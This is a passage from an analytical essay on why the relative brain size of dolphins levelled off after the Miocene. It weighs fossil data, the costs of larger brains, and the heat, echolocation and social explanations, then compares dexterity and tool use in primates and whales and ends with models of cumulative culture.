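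Serio and colleagues found no significant upward trend within toothed whales. The p-value, which is the chance that random wandering alone would produce a slope at least this steep, was 0.23 for the crown group (the living species, their last common ancestor and all its descendants) and 0.26 for the early extinct branches. Toothed whales had larger brains for their bodies than other whales from the start, and their relative brain size changed more slowly. To check the result, Serio and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time removing a quarter of the species and slightly rearranging the evolutionary tree. At most one of the 100 runs gave a significant trend in toothed whales.

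Serio and colleagues conclude that relative brain size increased in whales as a whole, but the p-value was 0.06, and only 37 of the 100 rearranged trees gave a significant trend. The estimated slope for toothed whales was also positive, at 0.005 compared with 0.007 for all whales. For toothed whales, their result is good evidence against a strong, steady rise but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

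### Whether "plateau" is the right word

"Plateau" fairly describes the average toothed whale's relative brain size since the middle Miocene. It describes the largest relative brain sizes less well and does not apply to absolute brain size.

The highest Miocene EQ in Marino and colleagues' table is 4.6. Three living species exceed it, and the Pacific white-sided dolphin has the highest EQ, at 5.3. That 14 per cent increase probably understates the change, because Marino and colleagues treated the Miocene fossil's whole skull cavity as brain. Waugh and Thewissen's formula reduces the fossil's EQ to about 3.5. The white-sided dolphin's figure comes from earlier published data, presumably based on weighed brains, so it needs no such correction. The living dolphin's EQ would then be about 50 per cent higher than the fossil's.

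Marino and colleagues list the fossil as a 14-million-year-old *Lagenorhynchus*, a genus of oceanic dolphins, but Nobile and colleagues date the origin of the oceanic dolphin family to the latest Miocene, several million years later. Either the identification or the date may be wrong. Without this fossil, the highest Miocene EQ is an uncorrected 4.3, from a *Kentriodon*, which still supports the case for large relative brains at that time.

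Absolute brain size clearly increased later. The table gives some of Marino and colleagues' figures. For the fossils, these are volumes of the whole brain cavity.

| Animal | Age in millions of years | Brain or cavity volume (cubic cm) | Body mass | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kentriodon*, largest specimen | 14 | 638 | 42 kg | 4.3 |
| Fossil listed as *Lagenorhynchus* | 14 | 1,344 | 113 kg | 4.6 |
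| *Orycterocetus*, a relative of the sperm whale | 15 | 2,189 | 423 kg | 3.1 |
| Fossil pilot whale | 1 | 4,166 | 901 kg | 3.6 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | living | 1,759 | 207 kg | 4.0 |
| Killer whale | living | 5,028 | 1,953 kg | 2.6 |

No Miocene delphinoid in the data had a brain a third as large as a killer whale's. Since oceanic dolphins arose only in the latest Miocene, the very large brains of killer whales and pilot whales probably evolved millions of years after the supposed halt. A killer whale has a lower EQ than the *Kentriodon* in the table because its brain is about eight times as large but its body is nearly 50 times as heavy.

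Killer whales gained no extra capacity if capacity depends on brain size relative to the body, as EQ assumes, but they gained a lot if it depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. By the equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for whales, the largest *Kentriodon* brain, corrected to 507 g, would have had about 1.1 billion cortical neurons, while a bottlenose dolphin has about 2 billion and a killer whale 4.7 billion. So even on the lower of the two disputed sets of neuron counts, some dolphins' brains seem to have gained many neurons during the plateau.

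### How much the missing fossils could hide

The fossil record of the last 14 million years is very sparse. Marino and colleagues' table has 21 entries for toothed whales that lived 14 or 15 million years ago, but only three that are known to be younger: a river dolphin relative from 6 million years ago, a relative of the pygmy sperm whale from 4 million years ago and a pilot whale from 1 million years ago. Another fossil dolphin is undated. The claim that the average stayed level therefore relies mainly on comparing one period in the Miocene with the present.

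The Miocene and modern samples also differ in their mix of species. Of those 21 Miocene entries, 15 belong to the eurhinodelphinids, an extinct family of long-snouted toothed whales. Oceanic dolphins make up much of the modern sample. An unchanged average across such different groups doesn't show that any one lineage stayed the same.

Comparing only delphinoids avoids this problem but leaves just four dated fossils from 14 or 15 million years ago, with EQs from 1.8 to 4.6. A rough calculation from these four and the 20 living delphinoids in the table gives the change in average EQ a 95 per cent margin of error of about 45 per cent upwards and 30 per cent downwards, so the average could have risen by two-fifths over 14 million years without producing a statistically significant difference. The real uncertainty is larger because this calculation ignores errors in the body masses and treats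 closely related species as independent.

Marino and colleagues may also have underestimated later growth, because they used uncorrected cavity volumes for most of the fossils, including the delphinoids, but brain weights for some living animals. Uncorrected volumes make the fossil brains seem too large. *New records of the dolphin Albertocetus meffordorum* reports that a correction of 2.1 to 19.6 per cent did not change the general pattern in toothed whales. But this correction left out the fluid, and Waugh and Thewissen's average for fossil whales is about 24 per cent.

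The fossils rule out a doubling of the average delphinoid's relative brain size since the middle Miocene, but they are consistent with either no change in the average or slow growth of 1 or 2 per cent per million years.

### Elephants and the human lineage

The relative brain size of elephants also rose in bursts and then levelled off. Benoit and colleagues estimated brain and body sizes for the ancestors of elephants from a family tree of living and fossil species. About 26 million years ago, EQ more than doubled, from 0.30 to 0.73, because the brain grew 3.6-fold while the body grew 2.3-fold. About 20 million years ago, it rose again, to 1.09. (These values are not comparable with those for dolphins because Benoit and colleagues use a different EQ formula.) Brain mass then stayed fairly stable, at 4.5 to 6.4 kg in the reconstructed ancestors within the elephant family, and later changes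 in EQ mostly reflect changes in body mass.

The sample is small, and the ancestral values are estimates. Still, the elephant plateau may have lasted about as long as the dolphins'. Elephants can grip objects with their trunks, so a long halt in relative brain growth can also occur in animals that can grip.

According to Benoit and colleagues, brains passed 700 g about 32 million years ago in whales but only about 1.8 million years ago in the human lineage. The date for whales may be too recent, since Waugh and Thewissen estimate a brain of 883 g for *Dorudon*, an archaeocete that lived 39 million years ago. Human brains have nearly doubled since passing 700 g, to about 1,350 g. *From fossils to mind* puts the human brain at three to four times the volume of other hominids' brains. Montgomery and colleagues found strong trends towards larger brains and higher relative brain size across primates,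 but no such trend in body mass. They note that until recently, toothed whales rather than primates had the largest brains of any mammals relative to body size.

The claim that dolphins had relatively large brains long before humans is therefore sound, but it is less certain that no dolphin lineage ever grew its brain as humans did. Marino and colleagues' table contains no dated delphinoid fossil between the delphinoids of 14 million years ago and the pilot whale of 1 million years ago. That gap is about seven times as long as the 1.8 million years in which the human brain nearly doubled. If a branch of dolphins had gone through similar growth and then died out, these fossils would not show it.

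## Why a lineage's brain stops growing

Biologists usually explain a halt in brain growth by comparing the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain. Natural selection enlarges a brain as long as one more unit of brain adds more offspring than are lost by growing and feeding that unit.

### The stopping point

In the earlier toy model, ability is the natural logarithm of brain size *c*, each unit of ability adds *w* offspring, and each unit of brain costs *k*. A little more brain then brings *w*/*c* extra offspring per unit. This return shrinks as the brain grows, and it falls to *k* at

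*c* = *w*/*k*.

If the payoff *w* is 8 and *k* is 2, growth stops at 4 units. If *w* doubles to 16, growth stops at 8. Growth eventually stops whatever the value of *w*, even with no ceiling on ability.

Suppose instead that ability is 1 − e^(−*c*), which rises towards a ceiling of 1 but never reaches it. The favoured brain size is now log(*w*/*k*), or about 1.4 units when *w* is 8 and *k* is 2. Growth stops at 75 per cent of the ceiling, because beyond that point the drawbacks of a larger brain outweigh the added ability. So even if ability has a ceiling, a lineage whose brain has stopped growing need not be close to it.

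The two versions predict different responses to a change in payoff. Doubling *w* doubles the brain in the first version but enlarges it by only 50% in the second. A lineage's response to new conditions is therefore more informative than its plateau. Delphinoids later rose well above the average EQ of Oligocene toothed whales, so the earlier level wasn't a ceiling on relative brain size for toothed whales as a whole.

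### Food, time and early death

The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, and 65 per cent in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement* (Yu, Karbowski and colleagues, 2014) identifies the energy needed to maintain neurons as the key constraint on brain size. If a human brain doubled in size and used energy at the same rate per gram, the body would need a fifth more food at rest. Shulman points out in the interview with Patel that a difference of this size could decide who survives a famine. The immune system could also use that energy, and infectious disease has killed a very large share of people for most of history.

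Shulman also estimates how much doubling the size of the human brain would raise cognitive ability. Brain size in people correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.25 to 0.3 and has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent. He counts a doubling as eight standard deviations and multiplies by 0.25, which gives a gain of two standard deviations in ability. He extrapolates the correlation far beyond the normal range of human brain sizes and assumes that size causes the difference in ability. But the estimate makes his view plausible that the disadvantages and benefits of a larger brain are close to balanced in humans.

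Harmful mutations are a less obvious part of the balance. New ones appear in every generation and damage every system in the body. Selection most quickly removes those that do the most harm to survival and reproduction. If resistance to malaria saves more lives than slightly better planning does, mutations that weaken the brain will last longer than those that weaken resistance.

Energy probably limits brain size less in dolphins than in humans. A 200 kg bottlenose dolphin uses about 10 per cent of its resting energy on its brain, assuming that resting energy use rises with body mass to the power 3/4, a common rule for mammals, and that dolphin brain tissue uses as much energy per gram as human brain tissue. This estimate is rough because living in cold water may raise the energy use of both body and brain.

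A large brain also needs time to grow and learn, and many animals die first. Shulman gives the example of a small animal with an even chance of dying every few months, and says that lengthening its childhood from 3 months to 30 reduces the benefit of learning by a factor of 1,024. If the interval is three months, that figure counts all ten intervals from birth, but the longer childhood adds only nine, so the factor should be 2^9, or 512. His point that the benefit falls exponentially as childhood lengthens still holds.

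A longer childhood is much less risky for long-lived animals. If half of them died every ten years, only about 14 per cent of those alive at 3 months would die before 30 months. Early death is therefore a better explanation for the small brains of mice than for a halt in the evolution of larger brains in dolphins, which are large and live for decades.

Learning time may also affect how useful a larger brain is. Shulman mentions a rule from the AI company DeepMind for how much training data suits an AI model of a given size. By that rule, the right amount for a human-sized brain would be many millions of years of education. Brains may well not follow this rule, but if they do even roughly, extra neurons are less useful to an animal with little time to train them.

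### Wiring, delay and heat

Growth itself makes brain tissue less effective. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain does, so they lie further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry their signals. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. Wiring therefore takes up a greater share of a larger brain's volume. Larger brains also group neurons into specialised clusters with few links between them, which reduces the number of long connections.

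A killer whale's brain is nearly four times as heavy as a bottlenose dolphin's, so signals have about 1.6 times as far to travel if the two brains have the same shape. Signals would need axons about two and a half times as wide to cross the larger brain in the same time, and those axons would use about two and a half times as much energy per centimetre.

Making neurons smaller would shorten the distances, but this has a limit too. Axons produce their electrical pulses with tiny channels that sometimes open at random. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. At that size they have so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. He concludes that axons in the cortex are already close to this limit. But he doubts that brain function as a whole has a hard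 limit like the speed of light, and thinks diminishing returns are more likely.

None of this rules out a dolphin brain larger than the bottlenose's, because killer whales are dolphins and have larger brains. Noise probably doesn't limit whale brains, because their neurons are large and widely spaced. Overheating probably doesn't limit them either, because water removes heat about 90 times as fast as air at the same temperature, according to an estimate that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite.

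The spacing of neurons probably matters most. In the equations that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, the number of cortical neurons rises with brain mass to the power 0.600 in whales and 0.933 in primates. Doubling the number of neurons therefore requires a brain 3.2 times as heavy in a whale but only 2.1 times as heavy in a primate. If ability in the toy model depends on the logarithm of the number of neurons, and a gram of brain is an equal burden to both animals, a whale's brain stops growing at 64 per cent of the size of a primate's with the same *w* and *k*. A gram of whale brain may be less of a burden, though, because it contains fewer neurons. The whale equation is based on the lower of the two disputed sets of neuron counts.

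### The heat account

The point at which a lineage's brain should stop growing depends on what the brain was useful for, as well as on the drawbacks of a larger brain. Researchers disagree about what whales' brains were useful for.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that whale brains grew in response to cold water rather than a need for more intelligence. Mammalian neurons work best at 36 to 37 °C, and an animal loses consciousness when its brain cools to about 25 °C. In *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* (2021), Manger, Patzke and colleagues date the enlargement to about 32 million years ago, when the oceans cooled sharply. They explain it partly by body size, since a newborn whale needs to weigh more than about 6 kg to survive the cold, heavier newborns need heavier mothers, and heavier mammals tend to have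 larger brains.

Manger and colleagues tested brain tissue from three species of cetaceans and eleven species of hoofed mammals related to them. They found UCP1, the heat-producing protein found in minke whale neurons, in about 90 per cent of the cetaceans' cortical neurons but 35 per cent of the hoofed mammals'. A related protein, UCP4, appeared in over half of the glia (the brain's supporting cells) in the cetaceans' white matter and about a third of those in their grey matter, but the researchers could not detect it in the hoofed mammals' glia.

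The figure of 90 per cent comes from only five brains, three of them from baleen whales in which every cortical neuron contained UCP1. In the harbour porpoise, the only toothed whale in the sample, the figure was about 75 per cent. Manger and colleagues acknowledge that it is not firmly established that these proteins heat the brain, and that other researchers have reported a disabled or missing UCP1 gene in some cetaceans. They answer that the protein is clearly present, so the changes in the gene may be specialisations. But even if cetacean brains produce extra heat, this doesn't show that they grew for that purpose, because an animal whose brain had grown for another reason would also have to keep it warm.

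In *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007), Lori Marino and 15 other researchers replied to Manger's original proposal. They argued that colder climates generally favour larger bodies, which lose relatively less heat, whereas toothed whales' bodies shrank during the cooling. This objection is weaker if Waugh and Thewissen are right that much of the apparent shrinkage comes from a change in how researchers estimated body mass. Marino's group also responded to Manger's point that whale brains have many glia per neuron, noting that this is normal in large brains. The later minke whale study by Avelino-de-Souza, Manger and colleagues supports them on this point. The ratio of other cells to neurons in the minke's cortex was what one would expect in any mammal with such sparse neurons, so selection need not have acted on the ratio itself. The study leaves open whether glia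 took on a heating role and whether the need for heat helped drive brain growth.

Manger also reported that relative brain size varies with the range of water temperatures in which a species lives. Two years later, according to Kieran Fox in Inference (2020), 17 cetacean specialists corrected the temperature data, repeated the analysis and found no significant relationship. Fox favours a rival explanation, but the reanalysis directly tested Manger's claim. Manger and colleagues repeated the claim in 2021.

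If the heat account is right, a lineage's brain should stop growing once it can keep itself warm, and start again if the water gets colder. One enlargement during a period of cooling, followed by a plateau, fits this account well. But Waugh and Thewissen date the first rise in EQ to about 39 million years ago, well before the cooling that Manger says caused it. The oceans also cooled much further between the middle Miocene and the ice ages, while the average EQ of toothed whales stayed about the same. Manger and colleagues also mention a second increase in relative brain size in dolphins, which a single period of cooling cannot explain.

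The heat account would also undermine the first step of the argument from dolphins. If dolphin brains grew to withstand cold, the size of those brains is little evidence of how much intelligence an animal without hands can use.

### Hearing underwater

Toothed whales navigate and find prey by echolocation, emitting sounds and interpreting the echoes. Marino and her co-authors cite tentative evidence that the skull and ears changed to support echolocation at about the time relative brain size rose. They suggest that early toothed whales used their large brains partly to process this new sense. According to *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, the high speed of sound in water also required faster processing. A large part of the cetacean cortex processes sound.

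But echolocation doesn't by itself require a large brain. Many bats echolocate with brains far smaller than a dolphin's, and minke whales have 2.7 kg brains even though they and other baleen whales are generally thought not to echolocate. If dolphins needed more brain for hearing than bats did, it must be because of how they use what they hear, perhaps by combining echoes with other information about their surroundings.

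On this account, brains should stop growing when better hearing no longer brings in enough extra food to fuel the brain tissue it requires. Relative brain size should therefore have risen when echolocation evolved and then levelled off, which matches the average for toothed whales fairly well. The account doesn't explain why delphinoids evolved larger relative brains than other toothed whales, which also echolocate. And if Waugh and Thewissen are right that relative brain size first rose in the basilosaurids, the increase began before toothed whales and their echolocation existed. In that case, echolocation could explain why toothed whales kept large brains, but not why brains started growing.

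### Allies and rivals

The most common explanation is that dolphins need large brains to deal with other dolphins. Richard Connor, who has studied bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, emphasises alliances between males, which help them gain access to females. In Shark Bay, alliances also join forces with other alliances. *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops aduncus)* summarises Connor's 2007 argument that selection favours social intelligence more strongly when a male has more options and their consequences differ more. If all potential allies are equally good, it matters little which one he chooses.

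According to *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*, Shark Bay dolphins and humans have both evolved multilevel male alliances and brains about three times as large as those of similarly sized relatives. Two cases can't establish a general rule, however. In *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat*, Connor, Cioffi and colleagues (2017) describe some bottlenose dolphin populations with no male alliances and others with simple pairs. Bottlenose dolphins can therefore have large brains without forming complex alliances, but this doesn't show what made their ancestors' brains grow.

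In *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains*, Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017) tested the social account by comparing brain mass with group size across 46 cetacean species. They controlled for body mass and for how closely the species are related. A curve that rises and then falls with group size fit the data (p < 0.001), but a steady rise did not (p = 0.67). Species in mid-sized groups had the largest brains, followed by those in pods of dozens to hundreds, while mostly solitary species had the smallest. Fox suggests that animals in the largest pods are relatively anonymous, so the depth of their relationships matters more than the number of companions.

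The tables in the supplement by Fox and colleagues are not entirely reliable on how large a "mid-sized" group is. Their coefficients for relative brain size put the curve's peak at about 27 animals if group size is in natural logarithms. The supplement labels the logarithms as base 10, which would put the peak near 2,000 animals, so the label is probably a mistake.

Fox and colleagues also searched published reports for eight kinds of social behaviour, including alliances, group hunting, play and social learning. They combined these into one score for each species and corrected it for the amount of research on that species. Species with larger brains for their body size had higher scores (p < 0.001). The article also reports a link with absolute brain mass, but the supplement gives a p-value of 0.37 for that link. The link between brain size and group size disappears when they measure brain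 size by EQ (p = 0.26), the measure behind most claims of a plateau. They may be right that EQ is the poorer measure, but their result still can't easily explain a plateau in EQ.

The study cannot show what caused what. Fox and colleagues compared statistical models and inferred that group size influences brain size, which in turn influences social behaviour and diet. But larger-brained species may be better at holding together groups of moderate size. The evolutionary biologist Robert Barton, quoted in Scientific American, warned against inferring causes from these correlations. He also argued that researchers need to study brain regions separately, because they can evolve differently.

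In the toy model, brain growth stops even when rivals drive it. This seems more surprising, because a dolphin that outwits its rivals leaves more offspring, and as its cleverness spreads, the next generation faces cleverer rivals. Suppose the benefit depends on an animal's ability relative to a rival with *C* units of brain, and equals *w* log(*c*/*C*). A little more brain still adds *w*/*c* of benefit per unit, so growth still ends at *w*/*k*. All the animals then have equally large brains and none has an advantage, but one with a smaller brain would do worse.

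The social account therefore predicts that a lineage's brain stops growing when the drawbacks of a larger brain outweigh the benefits, and starts growing again if changes in group life make social skill more valuable. This could explain the rise in delphinoid brain size if their ancestors had begun to live in more demanding groups, but skulls don't show how animals chose their allies.

Brains keep growing only if larger brains raise the payoff itself. Animals with better-informed companions have more to learn, so suppose *w* equals *vC*, where *C* is now the average brain size. For an animal with an average brain, the return on a little more brain is then *v* per unit, whatever the average size. If *v* is greater than *k*, nothing in the model stops the growth, although in real animals the costs would eventually rise. Shulman thinks human ancestors entered such a self-reinforcing process,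 probably driven by language and technology. Fox and colleagues propose a similar feedback in cetaceans between brain size and socially learned behaviour. The roughly level EQ of toothed whales suggests that this feedback, if it exists, has usually been too weak to outweigh the costs.

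## Whether hands, tools and culture decide what a larger brain is worth

If dolphins' brains stopped getting larger as they evolved because dolphins have no hands, then among other species, the more dexterous ones should tend to have larger brains. Brain size should also have kept increasing for longer in lineages that can grip.

### Dexterity and brain size in primates

Nearly all primates have grasping hands, but their skill in using them varies widely, so they are a good group for a test. In *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (2016), Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues watched 36 species of non-human primates eat in zoos and recorded 962 bouts of food handling. They sorted the bouts into eight categories by whether the animal used one hand or two, whether its hands and fingers moved together or separately, and whether both hands worked on the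 same object. Species that managed a difficult category could usually manage the easier ones too, so the categories form a scale of complexity from 1 to 8. A species' score is the average of the highest level it reached in each bout.

Species with larger brains for their body mass had higher scores (p = 0.002), even after the researchers allowed for how much each species lives on the ground. Based on their coefficients, doubling brain size at the same body mass is associated with a score about 0.9 levels higher, and living on the ground instead of in trees with a similar increase. To score humans, they watched people eating in a university cafeteria in Zurich, who averaged 5.4, a little above the 5.0 that the trend in other primates predicts for a human-sized brain.

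*Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) used bones, so it could include fossils. It treated a long thumb relative to the index finger as a sign of dexterity, because such a thumb makes small objects easier to hold. Across 95 living and extinct primates, species with relatively longer thumbs had larger brains. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 possible family trees, because close relatives resemble each other and so are not independent evidence. The link was significant on all of them. Doubling the brain goes with a thumb about 8 or 9 per cent longer at the same finger length. The link remains when hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) are excluded. Human thumbs are unusually long for a primate, but not for one with such a large brain.

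Tool use doesn't seem to explain the link. The 28 living species recorded using tools did not have longer thumbs than the others, whether or not Baker and colleagues adjusted for brain size.

### Which came first

We would expect these correlations if skilled hands made a larger brain worth the energy it uses, but also if large brains came first and made hands more useful. The aye-aye, a lemur whose long, thin fingers look poorly suited to delicate work, handles food in more complex ways than other lemurs do. Heldstab and colleagues point out that it also has a very large brain for a lemur. They favour a feedback loop in which hands and brains each made the other more valuable.

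Baker and colleagues suggest instead that some of a primate's extra brain tissue is there to control its dexterous hands, which takes a lot of tissue. If so, a dolphin has neither the benefit of hands nor the need for that tissue. Baker's and Heldstab's groups both found that more dexterous species tend to have a larger neocortex but not a larger cerebellum, which was surprising because the cerebellum helps to coordinate movement. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that the link may therefore have more to do with thought than with movement, but they had the necessary measurements for only a few species. Baker and colleagues don't separate thought and movement sharply, and their analysis does not assume that brain size measures general cognitive ability.

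A long childhood could also produce both large brains and skilled hands. *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny* describes how young primates acquire manual skills in a fixed order, with each skill building on earlier ones. Larger brains also take longer to develop. Slow-growing species might therefore have both traits without either having caused the other.

The fossil record suggests that human hand proportions evolved before large brains. Almécija, Smaers and Jungers (2015), in *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions*, conclude that these proportions have changed little since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Brain size in the human lineage has more than tripled since then. A capable hand may have been necessary for this growth, but hand proportions that had barely changed for millions of years can't explain why the growth began when it did. Capuchin monkeys and geladas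 also evolved long thumbs relative to their fingers, but their brains remained far smaller than ours.

The link between dexterity and brain size does not extend to all mammals. Heldstab and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no such link in carnivores, and suggest that paws built for walking may have limited what carnivores could do with a larger brain. But larger brains still seem to help carnivores. When researchers gave zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a latched box of food, the larger-brained species were better at opening it, while dexterity made no difference.

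### Animals that can grip

Other great apes have hands, but their brains weigh only about 350 to 500 g and they have built only simple tools. Chimpanzees and orangutans make specialised tools for extracting insects and fruit, according to *Solitary humpback whales manufacture bubble-nets as tools to increase prey intake* (2024). Hands are therefore not enough to produce either a human-sized brain or technology that keeps improving.

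Elephants are a harder case for the hypothesis because they also have very large brains. An elephant's trunk can pick up a single peanut or tear down a branch, and Asian elephants shorten branches to swat flies. Elephants live for decades in close groups and learn from each other. *Network indicators of cultural resilience to anthropogenic removals in animal societies* mentions that they learn crop raiding from older elephants. Yet their relative brain size also levelled off, and they have built nothing more complicated than these shortened branches. A single trunk may be a poor substitute for two hands with separate fingers, but if that is the explanation, the hypothesis depends on a particular kind of grip rather than on whether an animal can grip at all.

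Octopuses have eight flexible arms covered in suckers, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. But most live for only a year or two, and a mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so an octopus has to discover nearly everything for itself and has little time to use what it learns. Octopuses illustrate how little hands may add without teachers, but they are a poor test of what hands add to a large-brained, long-lived animal.

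New Caledonian crows show that toolmaking requires neither hands nor a large brain. They cut and shape wooden tools with their beaks to extract food, and their brains weigh less than 10 g. A dolphin can also hold things in its mouth, but a crow has the advantage of being able to stand on firm ground, hold a twig in place with a foot and see the tip of the tool as it works.

The ability to grip therefore doesn't predict which lineages kept evolving larger brains or which ones make tools. Hands could still make a larger brain more useful, as the toy model allows. The evidence from primates fits this weaker claim, but not the claim that a lack of hands alone explains why dolphin brains stopped getting larger.

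### Tools without hands

Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay wear sponges on their beaks. The sponges count as tools because biologists usually define a tool as a loose object that an animal holds or carries to change something else, or itself, more efficiently.

Mann, Sargeant and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Dolphins Carry Sponges?*, identified 41 regular sponge carriers, at least 29 of them female. A dolphin breaks off a cone-shaped sponge, fits it over its beak and swims slowly along the bottom, disturbing the sand. When a hidden fish darts out, the dolphin drops the sponge, chases the fish and later comes back for the sponge. Human divers tried the method with a sponge over one hand and repeatedly flushed out small fish they hadn't been able to see. *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation* reports 54 sponge carriers, and notes that the sponge also protects the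 beak from the rough seabed.

Calves almost certainly learn sponging from their mothers. Ten of the 11 daughters of sponge carriers took it up, but only two of the eight sons did. Mann and colleagues saw none of the 101 calves of other mothers do it. Sons see as much sponging as daughters do, so they probably differ in what they choose to copy. Males later range widely in search of allies and mates, which is hard to combine with a technique that ties them to a few deep channels.

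The habit takes up much of a sponge carrier's life. Mann and colleagues compared female carriers with other females in the same population:

| | Sponge carriers | Other females |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent foraging | 53% | 30% |
| Time alone or only with own calves | 83% | 49% |
| Average number of associates | 15 | 44 |
| Surviving calves per year | 0.156 | 0.132 |

By a cautious estimate, dolphins that carry sponges spend more than 17 per cent of their time actively using them as tools, compared with less than 3 per cent for tool use in chimpanzees and orangutans. The sponges help them catch fish that would otherwise be difficult to catch, but the difference in surviving calves between them and dolphins that feed in other ways is not statistically significant. This is only one measure of success in one population. Still, if a tool leaves its users no better off than their neighbours, it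 creates little selection for a larger brain.

Killer whales also make tools. *Manufacture and use of allogrooming tools by wild killer whales* (Weiss, John and colleagues, 2025) describes drone footage of the southern residents, an endangered population off Washington state. According to the University of Exeter, which took part in the research, a whale bites off a length of kelp stalk and places it between its own body and a partner's, and the two roll it back and forth. Whales of both sexes and all ages did this, most often with close maternal relatives or partners of similar age. The team saw it on 8 of the study's 12 days, and 404 Media reports 30 bouts in total.

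Nobody knows yet what the kelp does for the whales, though it might remove dead skin, strengthen social bonds or both. The university calls the behaviour the first evidence of toolmaking by marine mammals, while Science News' *Killer whales may use kelp brushes to slough off rough skin* adds "if confirmed". Whether it is the first depends partly on what counts as a tool. The 2024 paper on humpback whales makes the same claim for the rings of bubbles that they blow around prey, but a whale can't hold or carry these rings as the usual definition of a tool requires.

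Whales can use tools and probably make them, but each known tool consists of one material and involves one or two simple steps. Nobody has seen a whale use one tool to make another, or combine two parts.

### Learning from others

The main alternative to the explanation from hands is cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge and improve it over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist and the best-known defender of this view, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success much more to this shared knowledge than to individual cleverness.

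Henrich argues that human brains and hands are not enough without cultural knowledge, and his favourite evidence is what happens to clever people who lose access to it. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where local people lived comfortably. They ate the spores of nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but probably did not prepare them in the way that removes the toxins. Both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha, a local group, took him in.

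He also draws on tests that compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were about as good as the apes at problems involving space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Adults would do much better on all of the problems, but they have had decades of other people's knowledge, so we can't use their advantage to judge how clever a human would be without it.

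### The Tasmanian example

If technology depends on a shared stock of knowledge, a small, isolated population should lose some of it. In a 2004 paper, Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than people on the mainland. They had stopped making bone points and eating fish with scales.

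Henrich's model starts with *N* learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *α*, which is larger for difficult skills. Copies also vary by an amount *β*, so an occasional learner surpasses the model. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.58 + ln *N*).

The first term is what people lose through bad copying. The second is what they gain from lucky improvements, which are more common in a larger group because more people are trying. For a group of 4,000, 0.58 + ln *N* is about 8.9, so a skill improves over the generations if *α* is 8 times *β* and gradually deteriorates if *α* is 9 times *β*. A group can therefore lose difficult skills and keep easy ones without its members becoming less intelligent.

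Critics have attacked both the history and the model. Archaeologists have good evidence for the loss of the bone points in Tasmania, but some of the other items said to have been lost may never have been there. Giving up fish may have been sensible, because seals and shellfish were available and seals provided more fat. Dwight Read, an anthropologist, argued that the environment explains differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size does. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly against using population size to explain changes in ancient technology.

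The model also depends heavily on its assumption that everyone copies the best person. If learners copy only their own parents, the term ln *N* disappears, and a larger population no longer helps. The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys technology, but the model shows that whom animals copy could matter as much as how many of them there are.

### When culture makes brains grow

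Henrich's account explains what humans do with their brains, but not why the brains became so large. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which Henrich co-wrote, try to explain both. They simulated animals whose brains hold useful knowledge. A bigger brain can hold more, but it is also more dangerous to have. In each generation, an animal with brain size *b* and knowledge *a* dies before reproducing with probability

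(*b*² / 10,000) × e^(−*λa*/*b*).

Here *λ* measures how much an animal's knowledge improves its survival. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If *λ* is 1, filling its brain with knowledge lowers that chance to about 9 per cent.

Young animals can learn alone, gaining an amount of knowledge that depends on their brain size, or they can copy their parent and later perhaps a more knowledgeable adult. Copying loses some knowledge each time. Animals that know more can have more offspring, and groups that know more can support more members. Brain size and the tendency to copy both evolve over 200,000 generations, starting with animals that only learn alone.

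In most runs the animals continued to learn mainly by themselves. In a few, a feedback loop developed:

1. Animals that learn alone evolve somewhat larger brains and discover more.
2. Their groups now contain enough knowledge for copying to be better than starting again.
3. This knowledge supports larger groups, which contain more to copy.
4. Young animals spend longer learning, and get better at choosing whom to copy.
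5. The group's knowledge outgrows what any member could discover alone, so larger brains become worthwhile again.

The loop requires very accurate copying. When the simulated animals started out learning alone, the loop almost never appeared unless copying was close to perfect. When they started out as habitual copiers, accuracy above about 85 per cent was enough under a wide range of conditions. This would explain why cumulative culture is rare although many animals copy each other. Copying is of little use until there is something worth copying, and by then most species have settled into learning alone.

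Knowledge also has to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain. The animals' ancestors have to be good at discovering things alone, but not so good that copying gains them nothing. The most knowledgeable animals must not have too large a share of the offspring, or the population loses the variety it needs before copying can spread, and often dies out. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports a separate simulation, which also found that brain size and culture can promote each other's growth. This was more likely when some traditions helped individuals and others helped the whole group.

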